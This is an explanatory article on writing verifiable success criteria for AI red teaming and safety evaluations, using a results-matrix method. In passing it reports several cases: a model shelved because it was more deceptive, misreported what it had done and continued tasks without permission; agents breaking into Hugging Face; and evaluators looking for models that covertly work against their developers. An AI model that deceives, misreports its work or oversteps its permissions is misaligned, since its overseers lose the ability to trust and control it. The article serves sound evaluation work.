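# Verifiable success criteria for AI safety evaluation and red teaming

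## What counts as success when the job is to find faults

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which give the system a fixed set of questions and score its answers by a fixed rule. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, as an adversary would, and change their approach as they learn what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this freedom to adapt as a key advantage over benchmarks.

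*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for exercises in which skilled hackers attack a network. In AI, the target is usually a model that generates text, images or speech, and the testers usually want output that the developer has tried to prevent. A 2023 US executive order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". This definition includes no criterion for judging whether the effort succeeded.

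### Who orders the tests, and what depends on them

A test involves a commissioner who orders it and uses the result, a tester who carries it out, and a developer who built the system. One company often fills all three roles. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and that the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024.

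AI developers are giving outside testers a larger role, partly under pressure. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. However, OpenAI still commissions the work and has published principles it wants outside assessors to follow. These include time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors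 should test*.

Red-teaming results inform several kinds of decision. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list four purposes: to discover new risks, to stress-test safeguards, to bring in expert knowledge and to get an independent view. Before OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, testers found requests that got sexual images past the filters, and the company strengthened the filters. There is less evidence that results affect the bigger decision of whether to release a system at all. Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known exercises. Every one found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to hold the model back. The fixes may have been good enough each time, but outsiders often could not tell because the developers gave few details of what they had fixed.

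### Judging the system and judging the search

A success criterion states in advance what people must observe for something to pass. It can apply to the system under test, as in "in 200 attempts, the assistant wrote no usable phishing email", or to the testing work, as in "people with experience of fraud made 200 attempts, and covered every type of fraud on the list". Judging either the system or the testing from a list of findings requires already knowing something about the other. People can easily confuse the two because the same list seems to be enough to judge both. In the table below, "safe" means safe enough for the intended use.

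| | Strong search | Weak search |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe system** | Nothing serious, but perhaps a long list of minor faults | Nothing, or a long list of false alarms |
| **Unsafe system** | Many serious faults | Nothing, or one easy fault many times over |

An empty list is compatible with three of the four cells and a long list with all of them.

The length of a red team's list of faults can be a poor guide to how safe the system is. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed to jailbreaks, which are ways round a chat system's safeguards, that seem to have escaped the developers' own red teams, leaving an unsafe system with too few faults on the list, or none. In one of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers had little time and kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful output was easy to get there.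 Their list was long but covered little of the rest of the system. Strong testers will nearly always find something. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work according to which any output that a language model has some chance of producing will appear in response to a sufficiently long prompt. On that view, it is more useful to ask how much an attack costs than to hope for an empty list.

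Kaur (2026), in the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this ambiguity. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a test procedure produces harmful output if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so if the system is safe. A result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio of the result's probability with an unsafe system to its probability with a safe one. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one successful attempt raises the odds ninefold. One failed attempt has a probability of 0.1 with an unsafe system and 0.9 with a safe one, so it cuts the odds to a ninth. If both rates are 0.9, the procedure looks effective, but neither outcome changes the odds, because the attacks work equally well on safe and unsafe systems. Kaur chose these values as illustrations. To use the formula, a commissioner has to find out both rates for the team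 it has hired, which is harder than applying the formula.

### The parts of a criterion

Six terms recur whenever people try to write down what success is. The examples all concern a chat assistant that should not help fraudsters.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property one wants to know about, as distinct from the score | How well the assistant withstands people who want phishing emails from it |
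| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the construct | The share of phishing requests that end without a usable email |
| Indicator | The observation that tells people whether they have reached a result | The count of such requests in the logs of 200 attempts |
| Success criterion | A statement, fixed in advance, of what people must observe for a system or a piece of work to pass | At least 196 of the 200 requests end without a usable email |
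| Threat model | A statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources | A fraudster with a free account, no technical training and one evening |
| Judge | The person, program or model that decides whether a single attempt succeeded | An investigator who reads each reply and decides whether a criminal could use it |

Most problems arise from a mismatch between the construct and the other parts of the measurement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming used to produce qualitative information about weaknesses but now increasingly produces numbers, often without a clear account of what they measure. They separate the ideal standard for a successful attack, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks company policy, from the judge that applies it in practice, which is often highly imperfect.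 A better judge does not fix a bad definition. If undesirable behaviour were defined as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", every judge would agree on every case, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

Refusal is the usual proxy and a far more sensible one, but it is also incomplete. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Business Standard, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. An assistant can refuse at first and comply later in the conversation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare it with what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether a count of harmful replies tracks the intended construct, which is the added ability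 to do harm. Rewarding people for the count tends to make it a worse measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

### Observable and disputable

To be useful to someone outside the project, a criterion must also be observable and disputable. It is observable if a third party can see whether the specified result occurred, and disputable if someone who disagrees with the verdict can use a known procedure to show that the verdict is wrong.

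An outsider could watch a whole exercise and read every log without being able to tell whether the testers had followed the instruction "carry out rigorous red teaming", because "rigorous" doesn't refer to any particular event. If the outsider called the work sloppy and the testers disagreed, neither side could produce evidence to settle the dispute. A criterion can also be observable without being open to challenge. Anyone can check whether "the head of the red team signs a statement that the work was thorough" has been met, but no procedure exists for showing that the signature was undeserved. A criterion that is both observable and open to challenge is "a second investigator, who has not seen the first one's verdicts, re-reads 50 of the 200 replies and disagrees on no more than two". A critic can repeat that check and may get a different answer.

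The second-investigator rule could still be a bad criterion, because it could be based on a hopeless threat model. But people can discover that flaw and argue about it, which they cannot do when the criterion is just "rigorous". It is also hard to write criteria of this kind for some worthwhile safety work, because its results come late or where evaluators can't see them.

### How far real exercises differ

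Developers had not agreed on anything like this when Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and reviewed 104 research papers. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and included a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

The six exercises ranged in purpose from a specific worry about national security to a general search for "harmful" behaviour, which was more common. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used each round to choose the targets of the next. The testers were hand-picked experts, crowdworkers, members of the public or other language models. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Only three of the six led to the publication of specific examples of harmful output, and one of them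 led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks.

Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. So in about two thirds of the papers, reasonable people judging the same attack might have disagreed about whether it succeeded.

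Feffer and colleagues concluded that there was no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming. They worked from public documents, and companies may well have had clearer criteria in private. Yet when the US standards body NIST asked for comments, even firms with red-teaming experience said they wanted concrete guidance. Feffer and colleagues offered a bank of questions as a start. Under their proposal, organisers should state before the exercise the criteria for success, what they will compare the results with, and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they should report how the exercise did against those criteria.

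Even criteria written in advance are not neutral. Drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that a company organising a red-teaming exercise is already predicting how its model will affect the world. Those predictions determine whom it recruits, which scenarios the testers try and what the developer decides afterwards. If the organisers expect chemical weapons and hire chemists, the exercise will produce findings about chemistry. CSET adds that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that people often mistake its results, which are only an indicator, for a guarantee.

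Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, have since measured part of this effect. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. They then ran an experiment with a fixed attacking model and method, using 45 versions of real instructions to produce 22,500 attacks on five target models. Another model judged the replies. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not, but this gap is weaker evidence because the instructions with examples also differed in other ways. The attackers were also programs, and human testers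 may respond differently. Still, the results suggest that a short list of findings may partly reflect how the instructions were worded.

### Whether exploration needs a score

Some practitioners would say that all this misses the point of red teaming. Wood and Duggan, whom the 2024 review cites, hold that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one risks reducing the information people share about possible weaknesses. This is plausible, because engineers who expect to be graded have a reason to keep quiet about the parts they are unsure of.

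Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming can discover harms that benchmarks miss, because a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already described and new model abilities bring new ones. Their team wondered what a more persuasive model might make possible, connected one to speech software, and produced a working demonstration of an automated telephone-style scam. Similarly, OpenAI's testers unexpectedly found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice. A success criterion written a month earlier would probably not have covered either finding, and might have steered the testers away from it.

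The argument works well against scoring exploratory work by what it finds, but less well against having any criteria for such work. A commissioner still has to decide whether to hire the same team again. Whatever the testers found, the commissioner can check whether they kept a record of each attempt, whether a second person can reproduce a fault from that record, and which areas they did not test. An open-ended search cannot support a verdict on the system. It is misused when a company commissions one and later cites it as proof of safety, which Feffer and colleagues think verges on "security theater".

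A developer can combine open-ended testing with tests that have a pass mark. Ahmad and colleagues describe how open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in areas such as misleading images and images of self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten each prompt that broke the rules. A developer can set a pass mark for this automated test before the next model arrives, which nobody could have done for the open-ended stage.

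## Linking tests to decisions and safer systems

A pass mark is of little use until someone decides what happens if a system misses it. Without that decision, a developer can pay for a test, read the report and carry on as before. Governments and aid agencies have long had a similar problem, because they could usually show what they had spent and built but often couldn't show whether it had helped anyone. Many now use results-based management, in which they start from the change they want, work back to the activities that might bring it about, and write down how they will know whether each step happened.

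### Where the method came from

*Results-Based Management* (Meier, 2003), written for Canada's aid agency, traces results-based management to older ways of running public bodies. In the late 1960s, governments concentrated on budgets and cost accounting. In the 1970s and 1980s, aid donors, who were funding a lot of infrastructure, borrowed scheduling techniques from construction engineering. Management by objectives, in which managers set objectives and choose indicators of progress, was revived in the public sector in the mid-1970s. Its most common application was the logical framework, a planning table that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was already using in the early 1970s. Australia's government began managing for results in the mid-1980s, and many other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed in the 1990s.

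UN agencies adopted results-based management in the late 1990s but defined its terms differently, so the United Nations Development Group's *Results-Based Management Handbook* (2011) set out common definitions. A guide from Canada's foreign ministry (Global Affairs Canada, 2022) warns against the "activity trap", the management scholar Peter Drucker's 1954 term for concentrating on activities at the expense of results. A red team falls into this trap if its report to the board lists only hours worked and prompts sent.

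### The results chain

A results chain is the sequence of steps that leads from spending to the change people want. In one of the Canadian examples, the inputs are money, people and materials, the activities include hiring builders, and the outputs are wells that meet the specification. The ministry counts access to clean water as the immediate outcome, use of that water as the intermediate outcome, and better health as the ultimate outcome. The UN version has fewer levels, and the last one is called "impact".

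Three of these levels matter most in AI testing. The output is what the work produces, such as a report of faults. The outcome is what others do differently because of it, such as making a lasting repair. The impact is the lasting change in harm, such as fewer people losing money to fraud.

The handbooks disagree about what counts as an output. The United Nations Development Group counts changes in people's skills as outputs, while Global Affairs Canada limits outputs to products and services and treats new skills as an immediate outcome. If a red team trains the developer's engineers to recognise a type of fault, the output under the UN definition is the engineers' ability to recognise it, whereas under the Canadian definition it is the training itself. The Canadian definition suits a testing contract better, because the testers control what they teach but not what the engineers learn.

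Planning starts with the intended results and works back to the activities, the reverse of the order in which the work is done. The UN handbook tells country teams to begin with national priorities, then define outcomes that contribute to them, and only then define outputs. Meier wants planners to ask why they should do something, and what results they expect for whom, before they ask how. He says planners too often do the reverse and end up with projects that don't meet anyone's needs. A company with a talented team of prompt-writers will likewise be tempted to commission a prompt-writing exercise, regardless of the decision it has to make.

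### A matrix for a twelve-week test

An invented example shows the procedure. A developer commissions a twelve-week test of its chat assistant's safeguards against misuse. Twenty testers will work 40 hours each on 50 test requests, all for help that the assistant should not give.

The first step is to name the decision. Here, the developer has to choose between releasing the next version of the assistant to everyone, releasing it only to vetted customers, and holding it back. The developer wants less harm from misuse (the impact). That requires engineers to make lasting repairs to the faults (the outcome), for which they need reports they can work from (the output).

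The developer then fills in a results matrix. Each indicator gets a baseline (its value at the start) and a target (the value it should reach by a given date). The means of verification is the record or procedure that someone else can use to check the indicator. Assumptions are the conditions that must hold for one level to lead to the next. The UN matrix also has columns for the role of partners and for resources.

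| | Output | Outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result wanted** | Reports that engineers can act on | Repairs that last | Less harm from misuse |
| **Indicator** | Share of findings that a second tester reproduces from the report alone | Share of fixes that survive a retest within 30 days by testers who did not find the fault | Confirmed misuse incidents per million conversations |
| **Baseline** | 70% (14 of 20 findings from last year's test) | 55% (11 of 20 fixes from last year's test) | The rate over the past twelve months |
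| **Target** | 90% | 80% | None; the developer only monitors it |
| **Means of verification** | The second tester's log of each attempt | Retest logs, which the commissioner keeps | Incident records, with an outside reviewer checking a sample |
| **Assumption** | Engineers have time to make repairs | Real misusers work in ways that resemble the test | The developer looks for misuse as hard as before |

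The United Nations Development Group recommends settling the assumptions before the indicators, because a doubtful assumption can force people to redraw the chain. For example, if the developer's engineers are busy with another product until spring, better reports will not lead to repairs. The developer should free up some of the engineers' time before deciding how to count their fixes.

Naming the decision first also reveals a scheduling problem. If an engineer repairs a fault in week 11, the retest may not happen until week 15. The developer can either stop the search early enough to retest everything by week 12 or postpone the decision by a month. It should choose before testing starts, when nobody knows which option will be more convenient.

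The impact row has no target because the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look for them. A developer that doubled the staff who investigate misuse might record more incidents even if the real number fell. A target would give those staff a reason to look less carefully. The figure is still worth collecting. Global Affairs Canada notes that ultimate outcomes usually appear after a project ends, but wants projects to measure them earlier where feasible.

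### Who answers for which level

A test team can fairly be held accountable for its output. Testers decide how carefully they write a report, so they are usually at fault if a colleague can't reproduce a finding from it, but they don't decide whether engineers fix the problem. Meier distinguishes an organisation's area of control, which ends with its outputs, from its area of influence, where outside factors also affect the results. He thinks it is unreasonable to hold individual managers accountable for outcomes, and would rather appraise them on how well they diagnose problems, design solutions and adapt their plans.

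This could become an excuse, since a team that answers only for its reports has little reason to care whether anyone uses them. Global Affairs Canada addresses this by separating attribution from accountability. Attribution is how far one can reasonably trace an outcome to a programme's activities and outputs. Accountability is the duty to show that one is taking responsibility for both the means and the results. No organisation is solely responsible for the higher-level outcomes, but the one carrying out a project must still choose achievable outcomes, collect data on them and take corrective action.

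In the example, the head of engineering would be accountable for the 80% target, and the executive who ordered the test would be accountable for the release decision. The testers would not be penalized if a repair failed, but they would have to learn what happened to their findings and write the next reports differently if the engineers couldn't use these.

No one in the company can take sole credit for a drop in misuse, because it can have several causes. Suppose incidents fall by a third in the six months after the test, but over the same period the developer closes thousands of suspicious accounts and a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards, which may draw some fraudsters away. The test probably contributed to the fall, but the developer cannot tell from the incident count by how much. The effect of a repair on the assistant's responses is much easier to measure. The developer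 can run the same 50 requests with and without the repair, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

### How the chain breaks

More work early in a process can add surprisingly little to the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, so tracking coding activity would have greatly overstated the gain in finished software. Automated red teaming could easily have the same problem, because a program can multiply the number of attacks without adding engineers to deal with the results.

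The matrix above has a gap of this kind. Suppose the testers report 40 faults and a second tester reproduces 36 of them (90%). The engineers repair the ten easiest, and eight of those repairs survive the retest (80%). The project has hit both targets, but 28 of the 36 reproducible faults are still in the assistant. The outcome needs a second indicator, the share of reproduced faults that have a lasting repair, which here would be 22%. Adding it stays within the UN handbook's limit of two or three indicators per result.

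The link from test scores to harm is weaker still, and many safety benchmarks barely address it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on binary rates, such as the share of requests a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their scale. Most of the 174 without such a scale could count a crude insult and a workable plan for fraud as one failure each.

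Coverage is also narrow. Yu and colleagues count 81% of the benchmarks as testing only for known risks that their designers defined beforehand. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, and just two look for risks that nobody has foreseen. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

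They propose a simple correction to make refusal rates more informative about real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. If one query in a thousand is hateful and a model complies with 5% of hateful queries, it will comply with about 50 hateful queries in every million queries it receives. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last two columns below show their results, recomputed.

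| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Result by the formula | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.00153 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.00901 | 9,014 |

The formula gives the published results for violence and sexual content only if the two categories' prevalences are swapped. Either the calculation mixed up the prevalences, or the table has them in the wrong rows. The discrepancy could change which safeguard someone strengthens first, because the published figure for violence is nearly ten times the one for sexual content, while the recomputed figure for sexual content is almost six times the one for violence. The inputs are public, so readers can check the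 calculation.

The mistake doesn't change the general point. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse varies about ninefold between the categories, but the recomputed frequencies vary about 800-fold. A developer who looked only at refusal rates would miss most of that difference.

The formula is a limited guide to deliberate misuse. Prevalence can jump once people learn of a weakness, and a very rare category can still matter most if a single success would be catastrophic. Yu and colleagues want developers to consider severity as well, and give a rough estimate of legal liability as an example. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on a copyright test. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attacks, that 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, that the service handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that the average award is $31,591. Multiplying these gives about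 $13,600 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

Only the first of those five numbers comes from a safety test. The others depend on users, courts and the size of the business, which is a good reason not to hold a test team responsible for the product. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they tested models on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers assumed it had a platform share of 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

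### A test result that stopped a release

Test results sometimes change major decisions, though they stopped no release in the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. News emerged on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and continued tasks without asking the user's permission.

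The case has several parts of a results matrix, including a decision that depended on the results and a baseline from the previous model, but the target is harder to identify. In a statement quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She also said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the original report did not identify them. Without knowing the tests and the pass marks, an outsider cannot check whether the bar was set beforehand or whether an earlier model would have cleared it.

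It is also hard to say how much the tests influenced the decision. The Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI had just announced a halt to some training of its top models, after months of security incidents, and that its chief executive had backed calls for slower development. With the same results, a company under less scrutiny might have released the model with a warning. The tests clearly contributed, since OpenAI gave them as its reason, but they may not have been sufficient.

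The choice of indicators also mattered, because OpenAI would have seen an improvement if it had measured only whether the model finished its tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

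Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The release alone does not show that the faults are gone. The relevant evidence would be the new model's results in the two evaluations its predecessor did badly in, preferably from testers who had not worked on the repair.

### Objections to managing by results

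INTRAC's *Results-Based Management* (2017), a briefing from a British non-profit that trains and advises civil society organisations, describes the method as hugely controversial in social development. One complaint is that people increasingly associate it with linear planning tools such as the logical framework, and apply them rigidly. Red teaming is not linear, because testers adapt as they learn. Supporters reply that rigidity comes from applying the method badly, and that the UN handbook explicitly allows managers to change activities and strategies.

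Safety testers should be free to change their methods, but if a developer can also revise the success criterion during testing, it can lower the bar after poor results. Anyone who wants to change a target should have to do it before seeing the results it will be used to judge, and leave the old target on record.

Critics also say the method favours whatever is easy to measure. INTRAC quotes Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, who argued that the programmes easiest to measure are the least transformational. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern because they lean towards known risks, although people also have good reason to worry about those risks. Handbooks do allow qualitative indicators such as opinions and perceptions. A red team could, for instance, ask three outside experts each quarter which risks its tests are missing. INTRAC doesn't think better indicators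 are enough, and wants other methods alongside them that can pick up unexpected or negative changes.

Another objection to targets is that they favour changes that appear quickly, which is a particular problem for research. They also assume that people agree on what success is, which is often untrue for risks such as hate speech. The standard reply is to involve everyone concerned in choosing the indicators, and the UN checklist includes whether the people being assessed will have confidence in them. This may lead a developer and its testers to accept a common definition of hate speech, but users could still dispute it.

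Meier favours the method but warns that elaborate results chains multiply the indicators until collecting data takes up a disproportionate share of staff time. He recommends keeping only the vital few. In the twelve-week example the burden is tolerable. If it takes an hour to reproduce each of 40 findings and two hours to retest each of ten repairs, checking adds 60 hours, or 7.5%, to the 800 hours of testing. With 400 findings, reproducing all of them would take half as long as the test itself, so the developer would do better to check a random sample.

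## Writing a criterion that can be failed and contested

The targets in the matrix apply to the testers' reports and the engineers' repairs. The developer also needs a criterion for the assistant itself to decide whether to release the next version. "The safeguards are robust" doesn't work as a criterion because no test result would clearly contradict it.

Published commitments are often only slightly better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy under which red teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The words "highly", "consistently" and "greatly" are as hard to check as "rigorous". The reviewers found no numerical thresholds for these safeguards in the policy, and the closest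 it came was a remark that layers of defence might achieve "a high overall recall rate", meaning they would catch a large share of harmful requests.

In the running example, the developer replaces "robust" with a sentence that a test can contradict:

> The safeguards fail if any tester fulfils at least 25 of the 50 requests within 40 hours.

The sentence only works if the developer also writes down what its words mean and what will happen afterwards.

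### The parts of the criterion

The claim is the statement that a pass would support. In this example, the claim is that a person working alone cannot get help with half of these requests in 40 hours. Kaur argues that safety benchmarks are informative about specific propositions, which need to be stated. Without a written claim, the company can easily describe a pass on 50 requests as "independently tested for safety" on its website.

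In the threat model, the attacker has an ordinary account, publicly available information, no inside help and one working week. Writing these limits down prevents the developer from dismissing an attack that succeeded within the week as more trouble than a real criminal would take. It also prevents a tester from counting a success that depended on a password from a friend in engineering.

The test conditions are everything in the set-up that could change the score, such as the version of the assistant, the tools it can use, whether the company bans suspicious accounts during the test, and what the testers know about the safeguards. In the example, the testers get the same version as customers, so that the developer can't switch on an extra filter for the test and remove it before release. The testers also work separately, because if they pooled their methods, "40 hours" of work could represent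 up to 800 hours.

The developer then needs a rule for judging whether a single attempt "fulfils" a request. Two outside experts mark each reply against a written description of an adequate answer to that request, without knowing who obtained the reply. Without such a rule, testers would be tempted to count vague replies, and the developer to reject useful ones over small errors. The rule also has to cover repeated attempts and disagreements between the experts, because both can change the score a great deal.

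The threshold applies to "any tester" so that the developer can't average results across testers. If one tester gets the model to fulfil 48 requests and the other 19 get it to fulfil five each, the average is only about seven out of 50, even though one person has broken the safeguards and can tell others how. Requiring "at least 25 of the 50" prevents a single lucky reply from failing the whole system. It also means nobody has to decide whether a tester used one method or several. A universal jailbreak, which is one method that defeats a system's safeguards across most requests in a harmful domain, would meet the threshold, but so would 25 unrelated tricks. The test has a time limit because a sufficiently persistent tester can eventually get almost anything out of a language model.

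Under this threshold, the safeguards would pass even if each of the 20 testers got 24 requests fulfilled. They would also pass if the assistant refused 49 requests but gave a perfect answer to the most dangerous one. If one request is much worse than the rest, the developer should give it its own criterion.

The evidence to keep includes the 50 requests, every transcript with its times, the settings and each judge's marks. If records are missing, people have to rely on memory to settle disputes about the result. Reporting is often poor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which no developer's model report met a standard set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least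 ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Someone also has to declare the result. Signatories to the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to base the decision to proceed with a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and to define who is responsible for those risks at every level of the company. In the example, a test manager outside the product team counts the marks and declares a pass or a fail, so that the person who wants to ship the product doesn't do the counting. The executive who ordered the test then makes the release decision.

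The developer should set the consequences of passing and failing before testing starts. A fail rules out general release until a repaired version passes a new test, although the executive may still release the assistant to vetted customers. A pass permits general release but does not require it. The developer also needs a rule for a test that goes wrong, for example because half the team was off sick. If one tester still reaches 25 requests, the safeguards have failed. If nobody does, the safeguards have not yet passed, and the developer has to make up the missing hours.

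### Two scores for one model

Test conditions can matter more than almost anything else in a criterion. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under different conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to the ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The main difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed. The amount of reasoning differed too, because each score is the best result under its harness, but that explains very little of the gap. With both at the maximum reasoning setting, the scores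 were 62.7% and 98.6%.

If a developer had promised stricter security for any model that scored above 80%, it could have decided whether that promise applied by choosing the harness.

There is a reasonable case for testing models either with the settings their developer's products use or with a standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for product settings, two of which raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize prefers its standard harness for comparing companies, but now plans to report both scores with labels.

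However, labels can get lost when people repeat a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9%, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was already impressive.

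In a misuse test, the threat model should determine the harness. If attackers can use an interface that preserves the model's reasoning and lets them add tools, the testers need that interface too. With a weaker one, the model would be less useful to them and the safeguards would look better than they are.

### Five steps from the UK

In February 2025, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems published a general procedure for developers, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It has five steps:

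1. State what the safeguards must achieve. If the usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyber attacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should add which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep certain people off the system altogether, and others keep the first two effective over time.
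3. Gather and document evidence, for example from red teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. Third parties should either collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because safeguards that work at release may not work later. The AI Security Institute elsewhere lists the discovery of new ways round safeguards among the developments that matter for when to test.
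5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers. The institute also sees value in publishing a version, with parts removed if necessary.

The first step is the most useful, because a tester can check whether safeguards stop people but cannot check a rule about what people are allowed to do. The weakness is that the developer judges sufficiency last, and the institute's summary of the steps contains no pass mark. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and still define "sufficient" after reading the results. The AI Security Institute took up this problem three months later in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where it asked which measures developers should use and what thresholds they could set for a given level of risk.

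### From evasion time to a risk estimate

Its answer was a worked example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Safety cases are older than modern AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) notes their history in the aerospace, nuclear and automotive industries and wants AI developers to learn more from it.

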